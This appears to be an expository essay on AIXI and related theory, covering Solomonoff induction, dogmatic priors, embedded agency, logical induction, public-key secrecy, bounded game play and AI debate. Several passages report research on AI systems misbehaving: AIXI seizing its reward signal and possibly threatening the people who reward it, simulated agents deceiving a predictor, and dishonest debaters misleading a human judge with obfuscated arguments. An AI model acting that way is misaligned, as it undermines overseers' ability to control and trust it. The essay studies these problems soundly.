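AIXI is meant to cover every problem of acting well in an unfamiliar world, whereas perfect chess, Shannon's random codes and FairBot each solve one kind of problem. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) asks what would be left of AI if computing power were unlimited. He observes that playing chess would become trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. He offers AIXI as the missing definition. If complete unbounded solutions help people understand problems, AIXI should have helped them understand AI.

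AIXI combines a method of prediction with a method of planning.

### Prediction with every program at once

Ray Solomonoff published the method of prediction in 1964. It uses a universal Turing machine U, which can run any program, and it gives every string of bits x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (If one program is only a longer version of another that already prints x, the sum leaves it out.) Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. After seeing x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

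In a toy version with only four programs, each program's share of the remaining weight changes as the bits 0, 0 and 1 arrive.

| Program's output | Length in bits | Share at the start | After 0 | After 00 | After 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000… | 3 | 8/21 | 8/13 | 8/9 | 0 |
| 1111… | 3 | 8/21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0101… | 4 | 4/21 | 4/13 | 0 | 0 |
| 001001… | 6 | 1/21 | 1/13 | 1/9 | 1 |

After the first 0, the programs that print another 0 next hold 9/13 of the weight, so the predictor assigns a probability of 69% to another 0. After the second 0, that probability rises to 89%. The third bit is a 1, which rules out every program but the longest. In the full method, infinitely many other programs would also fit the bits seen so far, so no prediction would ever be certain.

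The predictor learns quickly from data, however long it takes to compute. If the shortest program for a sequence has 1,000 bits, M never falls below 2^−1000, no matter how much of the sequence has appeared. M falls by at least half whenever the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times in an endless sequence.

Changing U adds at most a constant to the number of errors this guarantee allows, because any universal machine can run another's programs after reading a translation program of fixed length.

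### The AIXI equation

In cycle k, an AIXI agent takes an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a reward r_k. It chooses

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Reading from the right:

- The last sum covers every program q that would produce the percepts e_1 to e_m in response to the actions a_1 to a_m. Each q is a hypothesis about the agent's environment. A program that conflicts with the history so far drops out, as in the table.
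- The bracket contains the total reward from now until cycle m, where the agent's planning stops.
- Each Σ over a percept averages over what the environment might send back.
- Each max picks the best action at that later point, given what the agent would have seen by then.
- The arg max returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes it, receives a percept and calculates again.

The structure is that of Shannon's minimax search, but AIXI averages over possible environments where Shannon assumed an opponent.

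The equation makes the agent explore, although it has no explicit term for exploration. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the hypotheses in which it gives 1 hold a quarter of the weight. With m pulls left, pulling only the first lever yields 0.5m. Trying the second lever once and then keeping the better one yields, on average, 0.25m + 0.75 × 0.5(m − 1), or 0.625m − 0.375. This is more than 0.5m when m is above 3, so an agent with at least four pulls left will try the second lever.

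### How much computing the definition assumes

A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding each program's weight once its output matches x. The total only rises, but nobody can tell how much further it will rise. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so it is computable in the limit.

AIXI itself is harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the agent with an unlimited future is not computable even in the limit, at least for some choices of U. Ties between actions are part of the reason. Babbage's tic-tac-toe machine needed a rule for choosing between two equally good moves, but it could at least detect that they were equally good. As a program approximates AIXI, its estimates for two actions may keep getting closer, and it can never establish whether the true values are equal or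 differ by a tiny amount.

The other difficulty comes from Hutter's definition of long-run reward, which assumes that the environment will keep responding forever. Leike and Hutter changed that definition and let the agent choose any action within a small margin of the best. The resulting agent is computable in the limit. They regard this as a minimum requirement, because an ideal that no ordinary computer can approach would be useless as a guide to research.

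| Procedure | Computation required |
|---|---|
| Perfect chess | Finite |
| AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version | Finite |
| Solomonoff induction | Computable in the limit |
| AIXI with a margin and the revised definition | Computable in the limit |
| Exact AIXI with an unlimited future | A hypercomputer, for some choices of U |

AIXItl considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. Before it starts, it searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate the reward they will obtain. In each cycle, it follows whichever of these programs estimates the highest reward. Choosing one action takes about t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000, 2^l is about 10^301, and the search for proofs takes even longer.

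Hutter considered it a key insight to separate how much data an agent needs from how much computation it needs. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. The rule for recovering the message from the public key is short, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it. Applying the rule means factoring an enormous number, which AIXI can do because it has unlimited computation. The task therefore looks easy if we count only the data it requires.

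### What people could argue about once AIXI existed

Hutter concluded that he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". If he was right, AIXI solves general intelligence in principle, as Shannon's three rules solve chess, and only practical shortcuts remain to be found. Other researchers used AIXI's definition to identify problems that a faster computer would not solve.

The best-known problem with AIXI is that it would try to seize control of its own reward, because its equation doesn't refer to the task the reward was meant to encourage. Hutter himself had written that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, and that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought it would probably avoid this, as most people avoid hard drugs, because such behaviour was unlikely to help it survive for long.

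The equation gives this reassurance limited support. AIXI values survival only because a longer life brings more reward, so an agent that could take control of its reward signal and also protect itself would have every reason to do both. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed several kinds of AIXI-like agent and showed that some, but not all, would take control of their own inputs. The episode supports Yudkowsky's claim that exact definitions are easier to criticise, because readers could test Hutter's expectation against his own formula.

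AIXI's influence on industry is harder to assess. In his 2015 post for MIRI, Soares wrote that the founders of DeepMind named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start building general AI. Legg worked on the same theory as Hutter, and his thesis describes how to solve reinforcement learning problems (learning from reward) in principle. But Soares was reporting the founders' reasons second-hand, and Legg was one of the founders. Even if the report is accurate, it shows that the theory encouraged people to begin, but not that they used it.

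Legg and Hutter have since co-written *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which calls AIXI the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. The paper accepts that this theory is arguably not the main source of modern advances in AI, and compares it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a combustion engine. Dewey found something similar when he looked for practical uses of AIXI.

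### A reference machine that ruins the agent

Hutter said in 2003 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but he could not prove it. He also gave an example that limits what anyone could prove. In one world, a certain first action leads to full reward forever and any other leads to none, while in a second world the results are reversed. No agent can know in advance which world it is in, so none can do well in both.

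*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a more serious problem, which is that AIXI's behavior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine U. In prediction, changing U adds only a constant number of errors, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no comparable bound.

The example with two levers shows why. Suppose 30% of the weight goes to hypotheses in which touching the second lever permanently ends all reward, and the rest is divided as before. Trying the second lever is then worth 0.7 × (0.625m − 0.375), which is less than 0.5m however many pulls remain, so the agent stays with the first lever forever. It never sees evidence against the prediction that reward will end, because that prediction concerns only what happens after it touches the second lever.

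Leike and Hutter generalised this into what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that a program can follow, they construct a universal machine on which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small amount. For example, AIXI with such a prior would keep following a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, and so earns a reward one third of the time, even though tossing a coin would do better.

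The bias can be very small by the usual measure. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.001, the bad machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the good machine's programs. A predictor soon overcomes a bias this small as data arrives, but here it determines everything the agent does. Requiring short translation programs between machines would therefore not exclude a dogmatic prior, and no one has found a convincing definition of a "natural" machine.

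With another bad machine, the agent has no preferences during a lifetime of m cycles. This machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All keys have equal weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same average reward. Every policy, including doing nothing, is therefore optimal.

These constructions also undermine the main claims that AIXI is the best agent. Legg and Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same machine U as the agent, but it can score close to the minimum if the machines differ. A program that does nothing can score close to the maximum on some tests.

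Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, every agent has this property. Suppose a rival chooses differently from a given agent at some point. Some computable environment gives full reward forever after the agent's choice at that point and no reward after any other choice, so the rival does worse there. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves the same result for a smaller class of environments.

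Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores enough for its average reward to approach the best available in any computable environment, whatever the choice of U. But it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. The standard is also easier to meet than it appears, because an agent in an inescapable trap meets it by doing as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

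Leike and Hutter were left with only optimality results for AIXI that were trivial or depended on the choice of U, the universal Turing machine. They suggest treating AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence. Discovering this problem so clearly required a complete definition of the agent, but did not require running it. Minimax search has no corresponding weakness, because the rules of chess leave the programmer no comparable choice.

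### Hypotheses with aims of their own

In 2016, Paul Christiano, one of the four advisors in Open Philanthropy's review, raised a different concern about the prior, which applies even if U is perfectly natural. Solomonoff induction considers every program, including programs that simulate whole universes. Life might evolve in some of those universes and produce agents who realise that someone elsewhere is making important decisions with Solomonoff induction. Those agents could make part of their own universe reproduce what that person has observed, and then change the output when a false prediction would benefit them.

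Christiano argued that programs of this kind might outweigh the true explanation. To predict the images from a camera, the true explanation has to specify the laws of physics and the camera's location in the universe. The agents' program has to specify its own laws of physics and a rule for where to read its output, but not the camera's location, because the agents can work out which cameras matter. If this makes their program 20 bits shorter, it has about a million times the weight of the true explanation, and it keeps this advantage as long as both predict correctly.

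The error bound is a partial answer, because a program that makes a definite false prediction loses all its weight, so such deceptions cannot continue indefinitely. But if a machine acts on its predictions, a single error at the wrong moment could be enough for the deception to succeed. Another answer is that the agents would probably fail. They would have to guess which universal machine the person was using and calculate the person's observations exactly, which might mean simulating one universe inside another.

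That calculation would take an enormous amount of time, but the Solomonoff prior does not penalize slow programs. A prior that did would give much less weight to nested universes. The danger thus comes at least partly from assuming unlimited computation, though a practical system that searched a large enough space of programs might face something similar. No one can settle the question by calculation, because no one can compute which programs dominate the prior.

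### An agent inside its own world

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to rewrite their mind. A real machine, however, runs on hardware that its own actions can damage.

In 2003, Hutter discussed the simple case of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good, which leaves it no time to learn about batteries. He recommended giving robots some built-in ability to survive, like animals' reflexes. This might protect a robot from flat batteries, but it doesn't explain how AIXI should reason about an event that changes its own thinking.

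Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains the agent or another AIXI. Giving it a hypercomputer and a larger set of hypotheses does not obviously help, because an agent that reasons over the larger set will usually be harder to compute than any hypothesis in it.

The most direct repair is to treat the agent's actions as more data and use Solomonoff induction to predict actions and percepts together. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter examined this assumption in the simplest possible environment, where the reward always copies the action just taken. They showed that for some sequences of actions, the combined predictor never settles on this rule. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they always add up to one removes the failure in deterministic environments.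 The troublesome sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one.

Researchers at MIRI found a more thorough repair in 2015, using imaginary devices called reflective oracles. An oracle answers questions that no program could. A reflective oracle answers questions about the behaviour of machines that can consult the same oracle, which seems to lead to a contradiction. For example, a machine might ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be wrong, but a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold, which here is one half. If it says yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, so the oracle has made no mistake.

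Agents with access to such an oracle can include one another, and themselves, among their hypotheses. At least one reflective oracle is computable in the limit, so a program that keeps improving its answer can approximate this version of AIXI. This version handles more of the problem than the original and is no harder to compute, possibly easier. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they see one serious limitation. The agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself.

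Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) built on reflective oracles in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents consider hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, and predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because most of one agent's description can be reused for the other. A prior that favours short programs therefore leads an agent to expect others to resemble it.

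This changes how such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If an agent faces an exact copy of itself, its decision to cooperate is evidence that the copy will too, so cooperating looks better than defecting. Unlike FairBot, the agents of Meulemans and colleagues don't need access to their opponent's code. They need only predict that similar agents will behave alike. Whether such evidence is a good reason to cooperate is disputed, since an agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice.

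These agents still maximise a reward signal, so they may still try to take control of it. Soares's diamond-maker would also need to recognise carbon atoms inside a hypothesis, and predicting its own actions would not enable it to do that. But modifying AIXI has given researchers a much better definition of the problem of an agent that is part of its own world than they had in 2003.

### From AIXI to programs that run

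In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, published an approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. They replaced the sum over all programs with a mixture of models that predict the next percept from a limited stretch of recent history, again giving simpler models more weight. The program samples possible futures at random, concentrating on the promising ones, instead of following every one. The same program learned several small games from rewards alone, including tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker, and made some progress at a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

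The program kept AIXI's division into weighted prediction and planning, much as chess programs kept minimax. Unlike AIXI, it is not universal, because its models cannot represent most environments. It showed that the ideal could lead to a working program, but Genewein and colleagues still describe scalable, practical algorithms as elusive.

Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, and score them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what came next. Solomonoff induction's total loss on this measure exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of a program for that predictor. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest viewing the training of a very large model on internet text as a limited approximation of Solomonoff induction. On this view, adding planning to such a model would follow the AIXI recipe, though they say it is an open question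 how far today's AI agents do so.

Some experiments are at least consistent with this. According to Young's *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on the output of random programs for a universal Turing machine, and transformers, the kind used in language models, predicted it best. Wan and Mei make the comparison explicit in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). They found that models improved more from further training on examples they had predicted badly than on examples they had predicted well. This agrees with the theory, but many other accounts of learning would also predict it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison.

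Young favours the comparison between Solomonoff induction and language models but thinks it leaves out training. Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence, whereas a language model learns from many separate documents and then applies what it has learned to a new one. Joining the documents into one long sequence does not solve this, because their order may add information that was not in the documents. For instance, if someone sorted them alphabetically, the predictor would also learn that order.

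He therefore adds another level, a predictor that assigns a weight to every universal machine, each of which makes its own Solomonoff predictions. When a document arrives, the predictor multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine assigned to it. Training consists of these updates, after which the predictor uses the new weights on fresh text. If the true source of the documents starts with a weight of 2^−1000, the predictor's total loss exceeds the source's by less than 1,000 bits. Over 10,000 documents, this is less than a tenth of a bit per document.

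Young also proved that the extra level adds no predictive power, because for any weighting of the machines, some single universal machine gives the same predictions on individual sequences. The extra level changes only the description, which now has a part corresponding to training. That description also fits an existing finding that language models learn better when their makers stop them from using one document to predict the next.

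In this case the practical systems came first, and Young altered the ideal to resemble them. He expects to have to alter it again. His predictor treats every program separately, even when thousands of them make identical predictions. He suggests that a practical system might merge such programs, reuse parts of one in another, and construct new ones as needed. New unbounded algorithms, he suggests, could include these methods.

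## Problems that unlimited computation removes or changes

No faster computer would solve some of the problems AIXI left open, and Soares and Yudkowsky want unbounded solutions partly because such solutions expose these problems. Other problems exist only because time or memory is limited, so they disappear or have a different answer on an unlimited machine. Soares told Cannell that nobody has to use extra computing power, but leaving it unused doesn't help when the problem is how to manage without it, or when an opponent has the same machine and uses it.

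Yudkowsky anticipated part of this difficulty. In *unbounded analysis*, he treats an empty solution as a sign that the theorist has left out a requirement and should add it to the problem statement. This advice works well for uncertainty about mathematics but less well for secrecy, cooperation and the supervision of AI systems.

### Why an ideal reasoner has no doubts about mathematics

An onlooker may be unsure whether a computer will print a 0 or a 1 because the output depends on a coin toss the onlooker did not see. Or the onlooker may know the whole program, which checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but may not have had time to work out the digit. Calculation alone can resolve the doubt about the digit, but someone has to look at the coin to resolve the doubt about the toss.

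Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. By its rules, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is even, that fact follows from mathematics alone, so every statement logically implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian reasoner must then be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

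Probability theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a box that contains a chain-reaction machine and has two exits for a ball. The theory lets a reasoner be unsure which machine is in the box. But a reasoner that knows which machine it is is also assumed to know where the ball will come out, however complicated the machine is.

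The assumption does no harm here if computation is unlimited. To find the probability that a distant digit of π is a 7, one can calculate the digit and answer 0 or 1. That answer is correct, but the method doesn't help a mathematician decide which conjecture to work on, or a programmer predict the result of a program too slow to run. Some mathematical statements would remain uncertain even with unlimited computation, because the usual axioms neither prove nor refute them.

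Researchers who wanted a better answer did not at first know what would count as one, so they listed properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have. Some of these properties conflict. For example, a reasoner who keeps checking cases of a general claim and finds it true in every one should arguably approach certainty about the claim. In 2013 Hutter and colleagues defined an assignment of probabilities with this property, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can approximate it.

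### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Soares and colleagues, 2016) drops that property but still requires that a program can compute the probabilities.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A separate process publishes theorems day by day. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner aims to set sensible prices long before the proofs appear.

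The idea comes from an older argument for the laws of probability. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti showed that people whose betting odds break these laws can be drawn into a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For mathematical statements, only an omniscient reasoner could avoid every such loss, because a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of π can be certain of winning against someone who has not.

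Garrabrant and colleagues consider only traders with limited computing time. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, and its running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The published theorems rule out some ways of assigning true or false to statements, and the trader's shares are valued under each assignment that remains. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

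Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 10, the trader would have risked at most $5, and by day 1,000 the trader would be $500 ahead. A trader can also profit without knowing whether a statement is true. If a share of the statement costs 40 cents and a share of its negation costs 50, buying one of each costs 90 cents and pays a dollar.

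Distant digits of π show how this criterion leads to reasonable uncertainty. Suppose that on each day n, traders can buy or sell a share that pays a dollar if a certain digit is a 7. The digit's position grows so quickly with n that nobody knows how to calculate the digit in the time allowed. Assume that a tenth of these digits are 7s and no trader can predict them better than chance. If the price on day n kept falling to 6 cents, a trader could buy a share each time and make 4 cents on average, and if it kept rising to 15 cents, a trader could sell and make 5 cents on average. To limit its losses, the trader would have to wait for old bets to pay out before making many new ones. In a market that no trader can exploit, the price on day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows. Much later, when the published theorems settle a particular digit, the price of its share moves to zero or a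 dollar.

Similar arguments show that prices come to reflect other patterns. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof establishes this for every input. For large n, the market gives a probability close to 1 by day n that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take far longer. The prices of the three separate outputs also come to total about a dollar.

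The traders' orders must change gradually as prices change. Without this rule, no price would be stable for a statement such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. If their orders change gradually, there is a price near 50 cents at which they neither buy nor sell. Reflective oracles avoid a similar contradiction by answering at random.

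Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices by brute force. The program lists every possible trader. On day n it combines the first n of them into one large trader, limiting what each can lose and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then tries sets of prices until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The combined trader's total gains stay below one dollar, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, so no trader on the list can make unlimited profits.

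"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm's running time as "abysmal". It also proves that nobody can calculate how quickly the prices of theorems approach a dollar. If someone could calculate the minimum price that a provable statement must have reached by each day, then any statement priced below that minimum would have no proof. This would give a general method for deciding which statements have proofs, and no such method exists.

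Logical induction is therefore an unbounded solution to a problem about limited reasoners. The traders have limited computation but the program that sets the prices does not, much as Russell and Subramanian limited the machine but not its designer. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Aaronson's essay on computational complexity as one inspiration for limiting the traders. If traders could calculate every digit of π at once, the only safe prices would be zero and a dollar, and the problem would disappear again.

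The theory also leaves out some of what a limited reasoner needs. It provides no way to focus the market on one conjecture, and it does not guarantee sensible answers about what would follow from a false statement. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could explain what its failure would imply about elliptic curves, but a logical inductor eventually gives that failure a probability of zero. This matters for a program choosing between actions, because it has to evaluate what would happen if it took the actions it will not take.

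### Choosing and forecasting without omniscience

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) deals with choices directly. In one of its examples, an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. As in Savage's example, standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, but here that is probably impossible in practice. If nobody can predict the digit, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

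One proposed agent faces a long series of decisions and holds an auction for each one. The bidders are programs that each recommend an option and promise a specific reward. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward. Programs that promise too much run out of money, but they also receive a small allowance, so the agent eventually tests them again. When the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed reward and a bet on a binary digit that nobody can predict, it learns to bet if the guaranteed reward is below 0.5 and to refuse the bet if it is above.

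In another example, logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. An agent must choose between two options. The first pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option on this problem, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent that always chose the better option would know in advance which one it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other. The auction agent learns to choose the first option, because the second pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it.

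The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the programs it tests, far less than logical induction needs. But it becomes reliable only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify the best way to spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

*Math for AI safety* also suggests that an agent that meets an unfamiliar program could use the market prices from logical induction to estimate how likely the program is to cooperate before anyone finds a proof.

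In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied the betting test to language models. They asked models for the probabilities of related events in stock-market data, then used linear programming to calculate how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the answers. The answers were substantially inconsistent, and irrelevant details in the question could make the inconsistency ten times worse. The test requires no knowledge of what actually happened. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that tests of this kind rest on the same principle as logical induction, although they concern ordinary events.

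Checking for every possible inconsistency is too slow, so Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, limits traders to bets on a few related statements at a time. He trained a small language model against such a trader, which reduced the guaranteed profit from bets on a statement and its negation by a factor of about a hundred. But in half of the runs, the model achieved this by giving uninformative answers, until he added a term that rewarded accuracy. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who gives every toss of a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails is consistent but wrong.

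### Secrecy against an unlimited eavesdropper

Cryptographers need some computations to be hard. In 1949, Shannon published a theory of secrecy that put no limit on the eavesdropper's computing power. He called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting an encrypted message does not change the eavesdropper's beliefs about the original.

The one-time pad meets this standard. The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1, and the receiver flips the same bits back to recover the message. For every possible message of that length, exactly one key would have produced the intercepted string, and all keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about the message except its length.

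Shannon also proved that no shorter key can provide perfect secrecy. Each key decrypts an intercepted string to at most one message. If a message has 1,000 bits and the key has 128, the string can decrypt to at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible messages, so the eavesdropper can rule out the rest. If the message is in English, usually only one of the remaining candidates will make sense, and an eavesdropper with unlimited computation can find it by trying every key. At a billion billion keys a second, this would take about 11 trillion years, so a good cipher with a 128-bit key is safe from this attack in practice.

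In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption, in which the receiver publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another for decrypting them. Two people can then communicate secretly without having shared a secret beforehand. Small numbers are enough to show how RSA, the best-known early system, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The sender transmits 31. The receiver, whose private key is 7, raises 31 to the power 7 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original number.

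An eavesdropper who sees 31 can encrypt 0, 1, 2 and so on with the public key until 4 gives 31, which reveals that the message was 4. With unlimited computation, the same attack breaks every public-key system in which the receiver can always decrypt correctly, because only one message can produce the intercepted string. Some systems add random bits when they encrypt, but the eavesdropper can try all of those too. With a real RSA key of 2,048 bits, there are about 10^616 numbers to try, and the faster attacks known for ordinary computers are still too slow.

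Soares's point about unused computing power does not help here, because the eavesdropper will use that power. Web browsers now routinely let strangers communicate secretly over a public line, but someone who took the theory of unlimited eavesdroppers as the whole theory of secrecy would conclude that this is impossible.

James Ellis worked out the principle of public-key encryption in secret for the British government around 1970. He later recalled that he and everyone else had thought it obvious that secret communication needed a shared secret. Shannon's theorem may not have caused this belief, but it would have encouraged it.

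Modern definitions of security assume from the start that an eavesdropper has limited computation. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed, roughly, that an eavesdropper who knows a message is one of two possibilities should do almost no better than guessing which it is. The eavesdropper's computing time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the key length. Logical induction limits its traders in the same way. Nobody has proved that any public-key system meets this standard, so cryptographers rely on assumptions about which problems are hard. The one-time pad needs no such assumption, which makes it useful when people can exchange long keys in advance.

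### A prisoner's dilemma with a hundred rounds

Limits on memory can help players cooperate. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. In each round, they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Perfect reasoners who know that they are both perfect reasoners will work back from the last round, defect in every round, and finish with 100 points each. They would have had 200 each if they had always cooperated.

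Now suppose each player must use a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. One two-state machine cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects forever. The table gives the best total another machine can achieve against it, depending on when that machine first defects.

| First defection | Total points | States needed |
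|---|---|---|
| Never | 200 | 1 |
| Round 1 | 102 | 1 |
| Round 98 | 199 | 98 |
| Round 99 | 200 | 99 |
| Round 100 | 201 | 100 |

Only defecting in the last round beats cooperating throughout. A machine that does this needs 100 states, one for each round, because it must cooperate 99 times before it defects. If it returned to an earlier state while both players were still cooperating, it would repeat the same loop and never defect. So if neither player's machine can have more than 99 states, neither player can gain by replacing the two-state machine with another, and they cooperate in all 100 rounds.

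Neyman's 1985 theorem, which Russell and Subramanian cited, allows many more states than rounds, provided the game is long enough and the players can choose their machines at random, so the limit need not be just below the number of rounds. In typical proofs of such results, the players start by exchanging complicated patterns of moves, and each punishes any departure from the agreed behaviour. Keeping track of the patterns uses up states that a machine would need to count the rounds.

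A player with unlimited memory cannot get the same result by leaving the memory unused. The opponent knows that the player could count to 100 and would gain by defecting at the end, so the opponent has a reason to defect first. The player would have to give up the extra memory in a way the opponent could verify.

Neyman's theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, because two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium, however small they are. Cooperation can also have causes other than limited memory, since people can easily count to 100 and still often cooperate in games with a known end. In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that perfect reasoners may cooperate for most of a long game if each thinks there is a small chance that the other is a simple machine that returns cooperation for cooperation. In that case, unlimited reasoning prevents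 cooperation only when the players are also certain of each other's rationality.

The auction agents of Oesterheld and colleagues can also learn to cooperate, although each considers only its reward in the current round. They learn from the rewards they receive and never calculate what defecting would have earned against the same move. As with Neyman's machines, cooperation is one of several possible outcomes.

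### Judging a debate between stronger reasoners

People who supervise a highly capable AI system may be unable to check its answers. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested having two systems compete in a debate before a human judge, hoping that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

The theoretical case for debate assumes debaters with unlimited computation. In chess, for example, suppose one debater claims that White can force a win from a certain position, and the other denies it. They settle this by playing the position out, with the first debater as White. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. The judge only has to know the rules and follow one game of at most a few thousand moves, instead of searching a tree with more than 10^12,000 variations.

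Irving and colleagues proved that advisers with unlimited computation let a polynomial-time judge settle more questions. Alone, the judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. With written proofs from one adviser, the judge can also settle questions whose answers have short proofs. With two advisers who debate each other, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE (those that need only polynomial memory), including which player has a winning strategy in many games.

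The proof assumes that an honest debater can always find the winning reply. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which this assumption failed. When people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could present a long argument that contained a mistake, but neither debater knew where it was. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

A question about factors shows why this is hard to prevent. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The honest debater knows from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal a factor. The dishonest debater argues that no factor lies in the lower half of the range up to 10^300 and none in the upper half. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater does not know which to challenge. Whichever half the honest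 debater picks, the dishonest one divides it again. After about 1,000 divisions, the chance of having guessed correctly every time is around 1 in 10^300.

An honest debater with unlimited computation would factor the number and always challenge the half that contains the mistake. An analysis that assumes unlimited computation therefore leaves out the whole difficulty, which is factoring, the same problem that protects RSA. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument that the other side distrusts, because dishonest debaters could then block honest arguments by claiming they contain a hidden mistake.

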